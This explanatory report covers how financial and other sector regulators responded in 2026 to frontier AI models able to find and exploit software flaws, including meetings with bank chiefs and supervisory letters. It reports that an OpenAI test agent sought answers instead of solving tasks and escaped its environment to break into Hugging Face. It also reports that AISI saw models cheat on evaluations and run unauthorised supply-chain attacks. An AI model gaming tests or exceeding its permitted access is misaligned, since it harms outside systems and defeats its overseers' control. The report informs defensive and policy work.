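# How financial, telecom, energy and health regulators react to new frontier AI capabilities

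## What are sector regulators, and which AI announcements did they face?

A sector regulator is a public body that oversees one industry and was created for reasons unrelated to AI. The European Central Bank, for example, supervises the euro area's largest banks. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission regulates telephone networks and licenses radio spectrum, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Food and Drug Administration decides which medical devices may go on sale. All four were familiar with hackers, software faults and failing suppliers long before 2026. That year, AI companies announced models that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and regulators in each of these industries had to decide whether to act.

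A few public bodies exist to test or regulate AI itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of a taskforce the British government announced in 2023, tests the most capable models, often before release. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. These bodies know the models well but have no authority over a bank's repair schedule or a hospital's backup systems. A sector regulator can examine and fine the firms in its industry but seldom has power over the company that trained the model. British and EU financial law partly closes this gap by letting authorities designate "critical third parties", which are outside suppliers, such as cloud companies, that many regulated firms depend on. The authorities can then oversee these suppliers directly.

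A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A capability announcement is a public statement by a developer or an outside tester that a model can do something important that earlier models could not. Some US agencies' documents from autumn 2026 use "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI".

### From a meeting to a fine

A convening is a private meeting to which authorities call the heads of regulated firms, often at short notice, as they did with large banks on 7 April 2026. It binds nobody and has the least legal force of a regulator's instruments, but the firms know that the officials they are meeting also supervise them.

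An advisory is a published warning or recommendation that is not binding by itself. Both regulators and security agencies issue advisories. On 22 June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) urged leaders to expose fewer systems to attack and to repair flaws faster (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026, *A Mythos moment?*). Firms also receive warnings through information-sharing centres (ISACs), which are industry bodies where firms in the same sector exchange threat information.

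A regulator uses supervisory letters, such as circulars and "Dear CEO" letters, to tell the firms it oversees what it expects of them, usually under existing rules. These letters normally create no new duties, but an examiner may later ask what a firm did in response. Many concern operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its critical services running, or restore them quickly, when systems fail or are attacked.

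During an inspection, a regulator can legally demand documents, question staff and examine systems, and it can then order the firm to fix a weakness by a set date. A binding rule applies more widely, to every firm in its scope. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology risk, report serious incidents and test their defences. The strongest measure is a penalty, which can be a fine, a limit on business or the loss of a licence. A regulator generally has to show that a firm broke a binding requirement before it can impose a penalty.

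Regulators' strongest tools are also their slowest. Officials can arrange a meeting in days, but a new rule commonly takes years, and only 63 days passed between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the public release of a model in the same class. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a review of financial authorities for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the authorities had mostly reinforced their existing frameworks for cyber risk and resilience and had not written new regimes for AI. The slow pace of rulemaking probably helps to explain this.

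### Flaws in shared software

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Suppose a bank's website shows the statement for any account number a browser requests, because the programmers forgot to check that the account belongs to the logged-in customer. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of attacking through the flaw, such as a short script that requests one account number after another and saves every statement. A patch is a change that repairs the flaw, here a line or two of code that compares the account number with the login. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developer does not yet know about, so no patch for it exists.

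AI models could already find zero-days before April 2026, but Mythos Preview stood out for turning flaws into exploits. Crisanto and colleagues report results from ExploitGym, which tests models on 898 real vulnerabilities. For each one, the model receives evidence that the flaw exists and must build a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 120 times, and Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's previous generation of models, 15 times. Mythos Preview's success rate was only 17%, but that was about ten times the rate of Opus 4.6.

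Such a model concerns every industry because hardly any organisation writes all the software it runs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three of the model's finds:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, let an attacker crash any machine that ran it simply by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg sat in a line of code that automated testing tools had exercised five million times without catching the problem.
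- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, together gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

The maintainers have patched all of these. None of the programs is specific to one industry, so a bank, a phone carrier, a grid operator and a hospital may well run the same ones. A flaw in shared code or at a shared supplier then exposes all four at once.

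Aldasoro and colleagues, also writing for the Bank for International Settlements, argue that a tool that makes flaws cheaper to find can favour attackers even if both sides adopt it equally fast, because a defender must protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. They estimate that each attempt at a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, though weaker models fail more often. They also point out that firms left to themselves will probably look for too few flaws in shared code, because the firm that finds and discloses a flaw bears the cost while everyone else who uses the code gains. Public bodies therefore have a reason to coordinate the search.

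Organisations are slow to fix known vulnerabilities. Verizon, a telecoms company, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cyber agency CISA defined as critical in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to figures cited by Crisanto and colleagues. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen or misused credentials. The value of a warning therefore depends on its lead time, which is the time between firms receiving the warning and the dangerous capability becoming widely available to attackers.

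### The announcements of 2026

The dates up to 1 July follow the chronology that Crisanto and colleagues compiled.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public |
| 7 May | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing |
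| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | A US export-control order leads Anthropic to suspend both models |
| 26 June | OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide after the US government lifts the controls |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners |
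| 6 October | Anthropic moves Glasswing members into a new three-tier access programme |

Project Glasswing was a restricted-access programme, meaning that it gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it offered access to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source code. The research group Epoch AI noted that some sceptics thought Anthropic's judgement of the danger was exaggerated. The 11 named partners were mostly technology and security companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and the list had no phone carrier, power company or hospital. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4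 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public report on the lessons within 90 days.

The June expansion added the missing industries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the new members' sectors. The new members came from more than 15 countries, but most firms and many regulators still had no access. Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

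OpenAI took a more open approach, releasing GPT-5.5 to everyone 16 days after the Mythos announcement. It relied on a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, under which its models refuse fewer requests from security professionals who prove their identity. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive with legitimate security work, not to be more capable than GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's own restriction of Mythos-class models lasted about two months. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general access and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block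 many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety.

Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter giving the order included no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached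 conditions, under which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Although no sector regulator issued the order, any bank or utility relying on either model for its defences suddenly lost access to it.

The July incident was the first in this sequence to involve a real break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with the usual guardrails off. The test drew on ExploitGym, but the AI agent looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. It exploited a zero-day in an internal service for downloading software, gained higher access rights and reached the internet. It then inferred that Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, might hold the solutions,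 and used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to run its own code on the platform's production systems. Hugging Face found limited access to internal data sets and credentials, but no changes to its public resources. Crisanto and colleagues see the case as preliminary evidence that skills seen in controlled tests carry over to real systems. They also caution that the case does not directly reflect the risk from public tools, since OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power. AISI later disclosed that, in AISI's own testing, Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on real targets through the software supply chain.

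Releases continued through the autumn. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered the September pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since released another public model, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price as $8 per million input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens. Glasswing participants were to pay $25 and $125 for the same amounts on Mythos Preview once their credits ran out.

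### What AISI measured

AISI gave regulators their main independent measurements of these models. One of its tests is a suite of 95 short exercises in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden token. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the hardest exercises, the expert tasks. Aldasoro and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 68.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 71.4%. AISI's first account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, put Mythos Preview at 73%. These differences are too small to establish which model is better, but the results show that GPT-5.5, which was on public sale, matched the restricted Mythos Preview within weeks.

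Short exercises test skills one at a time, so AISI also built two simulated networks, or cyber ranges, on which a model must carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" has seven larger steps and ends with the model disrupting the cooling system of a simulated power plant.

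In April, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. It failed on "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. AISI then tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and did not complete "Cooling Tower". The same post estimated that the length of cyber task a model could finish reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models were well ahead of that trend.

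The ranges are easier than a real target because they have no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A rural utility or a small clinic may resemble the test network more closely than a large bank does. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which further complicates the results.

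Stronger models have appeared since, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but as of 26 October 2026 AISI had listed no posts announcing their results on the two ranges. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026.

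## What happens when authorities call in bank chiefs over a new AI model?

On Tuesday 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the chief executives of several of the largest US banks attended a private meeting at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called it at short notice. The Federal Reserve is the US central bank and supervises the largest banks. Neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve published an agenda, summary or attendance list, so most of the details come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

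### The meeting at the Treasury

News of the meeting broke on 9 April. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the officials summoned Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. His bank was already a Project Glasswing partner and probably needed the warning least. Bloomberg gave these names as examples, so other chief executives may also have attended. All the banks were systemically important, meaning trouble at any one could spread through the financial system.

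Most of the executives were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks. They had a dinner early that week when the call to the Treasury came, one person told CNBC, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*. The meeting is therefore weak evidence of how quickly officials could have gathered the same people from around the country.

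Bloomberg's sources said the officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Insurance Journal, added that the officials told the executives to take the model seriously and use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The officials did not raise a specific threat to any bank. Some people familiar with the meeting thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the government's dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* reports that Anthropic executives also attended, but the other press accounts do not mention them. If they were there, the banks could have questioned the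 developer directly.

Named officials confirmed only the outline of the meeting. Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, told Fox News that Bessent had brought the visiting bankers to the Treasury, where he and Powell went through the cyber risks with them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat* reported that a Treasury spokesperson confirmed on 10 April that Bessent had convened bank chiefs to discuss AI. The Treasury also told CBS News that it planned more coordination meetings with regulators and institutions (*Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*). The Federal Reserve declined to comment. Reports about who attended, the advice to use Mythos and the absence of a specific threat all come from anonymous sources.

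The officials who did speak gave different impressions of how serious the meeting was. Hassett spoke of "a sense of urgency". Bessent played it down on 13 April, saying in an interview in Semafor's *Bessent* (2026) that the meeting "wasn't really to sound the alarm" and that it had been convenient to bring in the chief executives and hear their thoughts while they were in town. By 3 May he sounded more worried. Asked on Fox News whether Americans should fear that AI would hack into their bank accounts, he replied "You should", according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*. He may have learned more in the meantime, or he may have wanted to avoid a panic in April, and a summary of the meeting would have helped to show which.

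Financial institutions also warned the government that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems, according to Mueller (2026) in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. Mueller, whose sources were also anonymous, reports that Bessent took a larger role in AI policy after these warnings. He later helped shape an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models and put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cyber threats.

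Congress learned little more about the meeting when Senator Pete Ricketts raised it on 21 April at the confirmation hearing of Kevin Warsh, the nominee to succeed Powell. According to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026), Ricketts asked how Warsh would improve the Federal Reserve's risk assessments, and Warsh answered in general terms that the central bank needed to get ahead of the technology.

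### How Canada, Britain and Japan did it

The Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with the country's main financial firms on Friday 10 April, three days after the Washington meeting. It did so through the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, a standing partnership that it leads. According to the Bank's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group*, the group runs crisis simulations in normal times and coordinates the response to incidents that threaten the whole sector. Its members include the six largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance department and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the national bank regulator.

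The Canadian authorities were more open than the American ones, though they too published no minutes. Spokespeople for the central bank and the finance minister confirmed the meeting. OSFI said it was talking to institutions about the risk but planned no short-term changes to its guidelines, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). An anonymous source said executives met to exchange information, not to respond to an imminent attack. A week later, Governor Tiff Macklem said publicly that the financial system needed to "come to grips" with the risks from such models (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

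British authorities began with private contacts. Retail Banker International, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates financial firms' conduct) and the UK Treasury were in urgent contact with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence. They were also talking to the largest banks, and two people briefed on the talks said that banks, insurers and exchanges would receive a warning within a fortnight. The formal discussion took place on 22 April at the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), another standing body. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* lists its members as the chief executives of the eight largest UK banks, four providers of financial infrastructure, two insurers and representatives of the authorities, including the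 NCSC.

CMORG, an industry group, said publicly that the industry was "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This is weak evidence of readiness, because the group consists largely of the firms whose readiness was in question. Davidson's *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* (2026) reports that by the next day, the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance were warning banks and insurers to strengthen their defences with AI.

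Japan was the most open of the four. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama, who is also responsible for financial regulation, told reporters two days in advance who would attend and why (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). The Financial Services Agency, which supervises Japan's banks, hosted the meeting on 24 April. The governor of the Bank of Japan, the National Cybersecurity Office, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the heads of the three "megabanks", MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, attended. The megabanks also sent their chief cybersecurity officers, who would have to carry out what their chief executives agreed to.

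Katayama then took questions, and the Financial Services Agency published a transcript. The minister declined to repeat what the central bank governor had said, but summarised the banks' position, which was that they were gathering information about the threat and could not work out its full extent on their own. Katayama admitted that the authorities did not yet know where or how a more capable attacker would cause disruption. Everyone at the meeting agreed to set up a working group, which the minister called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance. Katayama wanted IT companies in it because they would distribute the patches.

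The working group grew to 36 organisations, including internet banks and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Okasaka in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*. Bessent visited Tokyo two days before the group's first scheduled meeting. Katayama said afterwards that the United States was moving towards sharing what it had learned from the AI companies, according to the Financial Services Agency. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that the megabanks used the visit to seek access to Mythos, and that the US side signalled it would consider the idea favourably.

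Authorities in both Canada and Britain followed up with written messages to a wider group of firms, according to GDN Online and regalert.today. The US Treasury held its own broader discussion, which it summarised in its *AI Innovation Series* (2026).

| Meeting | What the authorities put in writing | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 7 April | No record of the meeting | Treasury roundtable on AI and cybersecurity, with a published summary, 27 April |
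| Canada, 10 April | Short statements to the press | OSFI email to company executives, 29 April |
| United Kingdom, 22 April | CMORG statement | CMORG webinar on reducing the risks, 14 May; joint statement by the government and financial authorities, 15 May |
| Japan, 24 April | Transcript of the minister's press conference | First working group meeting, scheduled for 14 May |

The Treasury's roundtable brought together banks, asset managers, insurers, technology firms and regulators. It was the third in a series, so it was not purely a response to Mythos, and the public summary does not mention the model. The summary sets out participants' requests without attributing them to particular firms, which shows that the Treasury could describe a sensitive discussion publicly without exposing individual banks.

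### Can an unrecorded warning create legal risk?

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that the missing record leaves the banks that attended on 7 April legally exposed. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Shah writes that a warning from two of the country's most senior financial officials can affect the legal standard a bank is later held to, even if the officials give no order. If hackers broke into one of these banks in 2027 and its shareholders sued, the court would have to decide whether the bank had responded properly to the warning, without any official account of what its chief executive had heard.

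Shah begins with the duties of company directors. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, a board must try in good faith to maintain a system for reporting the most serious risks to it, and must act on the red flags that system reveals. The duty dates from the 1996 *Caremark* case. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose board had allegedly made no effort to monitor food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Directors who persistently ignore red flags can be personally liable. No court has decided whether a spoken warning from the Treasury secretary counts as a red flag. It plausibly does, but the law requires directors to act in good faith, not to prevent every break-in. A board that discussed Mythos and sped up its patching would have a strong defence, with or without an official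 summary.

The next doctrine concerns what companies tell investors. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and to explain how their boards oversee them. Shah argues that a bank's lawyers cannot judge whether its disclosures are still adequate unless they know what the officials told its chief executive. This difficulty is real but was probably small in this case because, if the press accounts are right, the officials raised no specific threat and Anthropic publicly described the model's abilities that same day. The difficulty would be much greater if a future briefing identified a flaw in a particular bank's systems.

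Shah's last doctrine comes from consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices, and in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) a federal appeals court agreed that these could include a hotel chain's poor data security. Whether a company's security is reasonable depends partly on what the company knew, so a personal warning raises the standard. The doctrine applies poorly to banks because the FTC Act exempts them from the commission's authority. Banking regulators can enforce the same prohibition, and Shah points out that private plaintiffs might use the *Wyndham* standard, but a software supplier at a similar meeting would face a more direct risk.

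A bank can also make its own record. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the chief executives were barred from writing down what they heard and briefing their boards the next day. Shah answers that every bank's lawyers will then produce their own version, which the officials can neither check nor correct. Law firms began advising companies within days. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo of 15 April, relied on news reports to describe the meeting. It advised companies to review how they patch software, choose suppliers, control access and detect intruders, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

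### Four rules for the next meeting

Shah wants the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators to issue joint guidance with the cyber agency CISA. It could take the form of a supervisory letter, which the agencies could issue without the public consultation that a binding rule requires. The guidance would cover four points:

1. **When to meet.** Officials would look for credible evidence that a model is far better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws, evidence that someone has used those abilities on software the supervised firms run, and a finding that existing supervisory channels are inadequate. They would remain free to call meetings in other circumstances.
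2. **Who must come.** Each institution's most senior executive would attend in person. The list would cover systemically important banks, other financial companies that the government has designated as systemically important, and major energy and healthcare organisations.
3. **What to record.** The agencies would send attendees a written summary by a set deadline. It would stay confidential under the bank examination privilege, which allows regulators to resist handing their supervisory exchanges with banks to people suing those banks.
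4. **What to do afterwards.** Each organisation would pass the summary to its board's risk committee, document its analysis and include the findings in its regular risk assessments.

Two precedents support the idea that informal practice eventually needs written rules. Bank regulators coordinated informally for years on how banks reported cyber incidents before adopting a common rule in 2021. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued emergency orders to pipeline companies, which it had to revise over the next two years. Shah attributes the revisions to a lack of procedural detail in the original orders.

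Shah says the proposal would leave firms' obligations unchanged, but its fourth rule gives attendees several new tasks, and a supervisory letter is normally not binding. The privilege is a poor fit for the energy and healthcare companies on the attendance list, because bank regulators do not examine them. The privilege also belongs to the regulator, and a bank generally needs the agency's permission to disclose confidential supervisory information, even to show a court an official summary proving that it acted sensibly. The summary would be more useful inside the bank, where directors and lawyers could work from the same text.

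Shah acknowledges that officials have reasons not to keep written records. Opponents in a lawsuit may obtain them, and they can become informal precedents that limit what a regulator does next time. Bankers may also say less about their own weaknesses if someone is taking notes. The Treasury's roundtable gives some support to this last concern, since participants suggested non-punitive approaches to encourage timely incident reports.

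The need for speed justifies light preparation, but officials can still write a summary afterwards. Confidentiality is a stronger argument against a summary, particularly if a briefing covers unpatched flaws. But on 7 April the officials reportedly gave a general warning, and the meeting stayed secret for only two days. The press then supplied the public account, which Bessent complained was overdramatised. Katayama worried as much as anyone about a loss of confidence in the banks, but still announced Japan's meeting in advance and answered questions about it the same afternoon. The Treasury could, with little trouble, have given attendees a short confidential summary and published a few sentences about the meeting's purpose. The case for fixed attendance rules is weaker, because under strict rules Dimon's absence would have counted as a failure even though JPMorgan already had access to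 the model.

### The banks outside the room

The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and the reports name six that received an invitation. Officials had good reason to start with the largest, because a failure at one of them would do the most damage and a small group can meet within hours. Large banks also have the staff to test a new model against their own systems. Insurance Journal reported that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were doing so within days of the meeting.

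By mid-April, a small bank could read public memos such as Sullivan & Cromwell's and press accounts of the meeting, but it could not ask Bessent or Powell what to do first. A bank without access to Mythos could not follow the advice to run it against its own systems. Written guidance from regulators reached a wider group later, but until then the banks with the most security staff also had the best information.

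There is little public evidence of how smaller banks fared in those first weeks. In Tokyo, a reporter suggested that regional banks and *shinkin* banks, which are local cooperative lenders, were particularly vulnerable and asked what the government would do for them. Katayama replied that the Financial Services Agency supervised all these institutions and must not allow any loss of confidence in the system, but offered no specific measure. The later working group extended beyond the megabanks. In Washington, some participants in the U.S. Treasury roundtable wanted "sandboxes", controlled settings in which smaller firms could experiment with AI. Several firms also complained that suppliers might adopt AI tools without telling them. That problem is likely to be worse for a small bank that buys most of its technology and has little bargaining power with its suppliers.

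Neglecting small banks can also put large ones at risk, because they share payment systems. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for instant transfers, is open to institutions with an account there. Mueller reports that it carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, at an average of over $5 million per transfer. If Fedwire failed, Mueller adds, the private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic. Canada and Britain invited the operators of some shared infrastructure through their standing groups, and Japan invited its main stock exchange. Reports on the Washington meeting mention only bank chiefs, although the Federal Reserve, which runs Fedwire, was one of the hosts.

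## What did financial regulators' letters ask firms to do?

In autumn 2025, half a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, financial authorities still discussed AI-assisted hacking mainly as something that might happen. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises G7 finance ministers and central bank governors, issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity that listed automated exploit development alongside other dangers such as deepfakes, tailored phishing emails and tampering with the data that banks use to train their own models. The group offered firms questions to consider, such as whether their incident plans took account of AI-enhanced attacks. It said it was not setting guidance or regulatory expectations, and it gave no view on how fast a bank should fix a flaw.

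Between 24 April and 7 July 2026, financial regulators in eight jurisdictions wrote to firms, mainly about the speed of attacks. They said that attackers would soon move faster and that firms had to check whether their defences could keep up.

### Who wrote to whom

Some regulators wrote to specialist executives. OSFI, the Canadian regulator, sent a short bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to chief technology, security and risk officers, according to Retail Banker International, which cited documents obtained by Reuters. The New York Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and money transmitters in the state, issued two letters on 21 May. It addressed the letter on frontier models to chief information security officers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments*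 (2026). The other letter lists measures for any period of heightened cyber threat.

Other regulators wrote to firms' leaders. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, sent their chief executives a circular, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator sent its own circular to brokers and crypto platforms the same day, according to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), she described a long-term shift that was not tied to any single tool. Australia's markets regulator, ASIC (2026), wrote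 to licensed firms and their directors. It named Claude Mythos in its press release but not in the letter.

The remaining regulators addressed whole sectors. The Prudential Authority (2026), the part of South Africa's central bank that supervises banks and insurers, was the first to do so, on 24 April. APRA (2026), which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, followed on 30 April. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May. Japan's Financial Services Agency made its request in *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026), which came out of the working group that the authorities and banks had agreed to set up in April.

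| Date in 2026 | Issuer | Addressees | Legal force | Most specific demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | South Africa: Prudential Authority | All supervised institutions | Expectations that reinforce an existing standard | Decide in advance who may order containment and recovery |
| 29 April | Canada: OSFI | Technology, security and risk chiefs | Sound practices, used at firms' discretion | Keep an up-to-date inventory of the systems behind critical operations |
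| 30 April | Australia: APRA | All regulated firms | Expectations under existing standards, with a warning of enforcement | Map the AI supply chain, including suppliers' own suppliers |
| 8 May | Australia: ASIC | Licensees and directors | Existing duties, no new expectations | Discuss the letter at the board and its risk committee |
| 15 May | United Kingdom: FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Regulated firms and market infrastructure | No new expectations | Repair flaws faster and at scale, with automation where appropriate |
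| 21 May | New York Department of Financial Services (two letters) | Security chiefs; all firms under its cybersecurity regulation | No new legal requirements | Speed up repairs to internet-facing systems |
| 22 May | Japan: Financial Services Agency | Representatives of financial firms | Formal request | Act within about a month and secure patching at night and on holidays |
| 2 June | Hong Kong: HKMA | Chief executives of banks and other deposit-takers | Circular under existing requirements | Reconsider any decision not to keep a secure third backup |
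| 7 July | European Central Bank | Chief executives of large euro-area banks | Supervisory request in line with a binding EU regulation | Submit an action plan by 31 October |
| July | Canada: OSFI (second bulletin) | Financial institutions | Sound practices, used at firms' discretion | Give each AI agent its own identity and short-lived access |

The table includes no US federal regulator, although the first emergency meeting took place in Washington. For the Federal Reserve, Crisanto and colleagues list a speech and congressional testimony by Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, but no letter to banks. Bowman called for regular communication with banks of all sizes and for rules flexible enough for each bank to adopt AI in its own way.

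Nearly every regulator said it was not creating new duties. APRA said it was proposing no additional requirements "at this stage". OSFI's frontier AI bulletin has the least legal force, since OSFI's *Technology Risk Bulletin* page describes all such bulletins as sound practices, not regulatory expectations. OSFI uses the words "we expect" in the bulletin only where it restates guidelines that already apply.

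These denials are legally accurate, but they understate the pressure on firms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients that the New York letters indicate what examiners will expect. Buch asked for a plan that names responsible staff and sets dates, and the ECB team assigned to each bank will monitor progress against it. Preparing the plan is new work, even though the underlying duties come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Breaking existing law can also be expensive. ASIC reminded firms of its case against FIIG Securities, a bond broker that an Australian court ordered to pay 2.5 million Australian dollars over cybersecurity failures. Based on that judgment, ASIC said that cyber risk management must be demonstrably effective and proportionate to the business.

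### What boards must decide, and what firms must list

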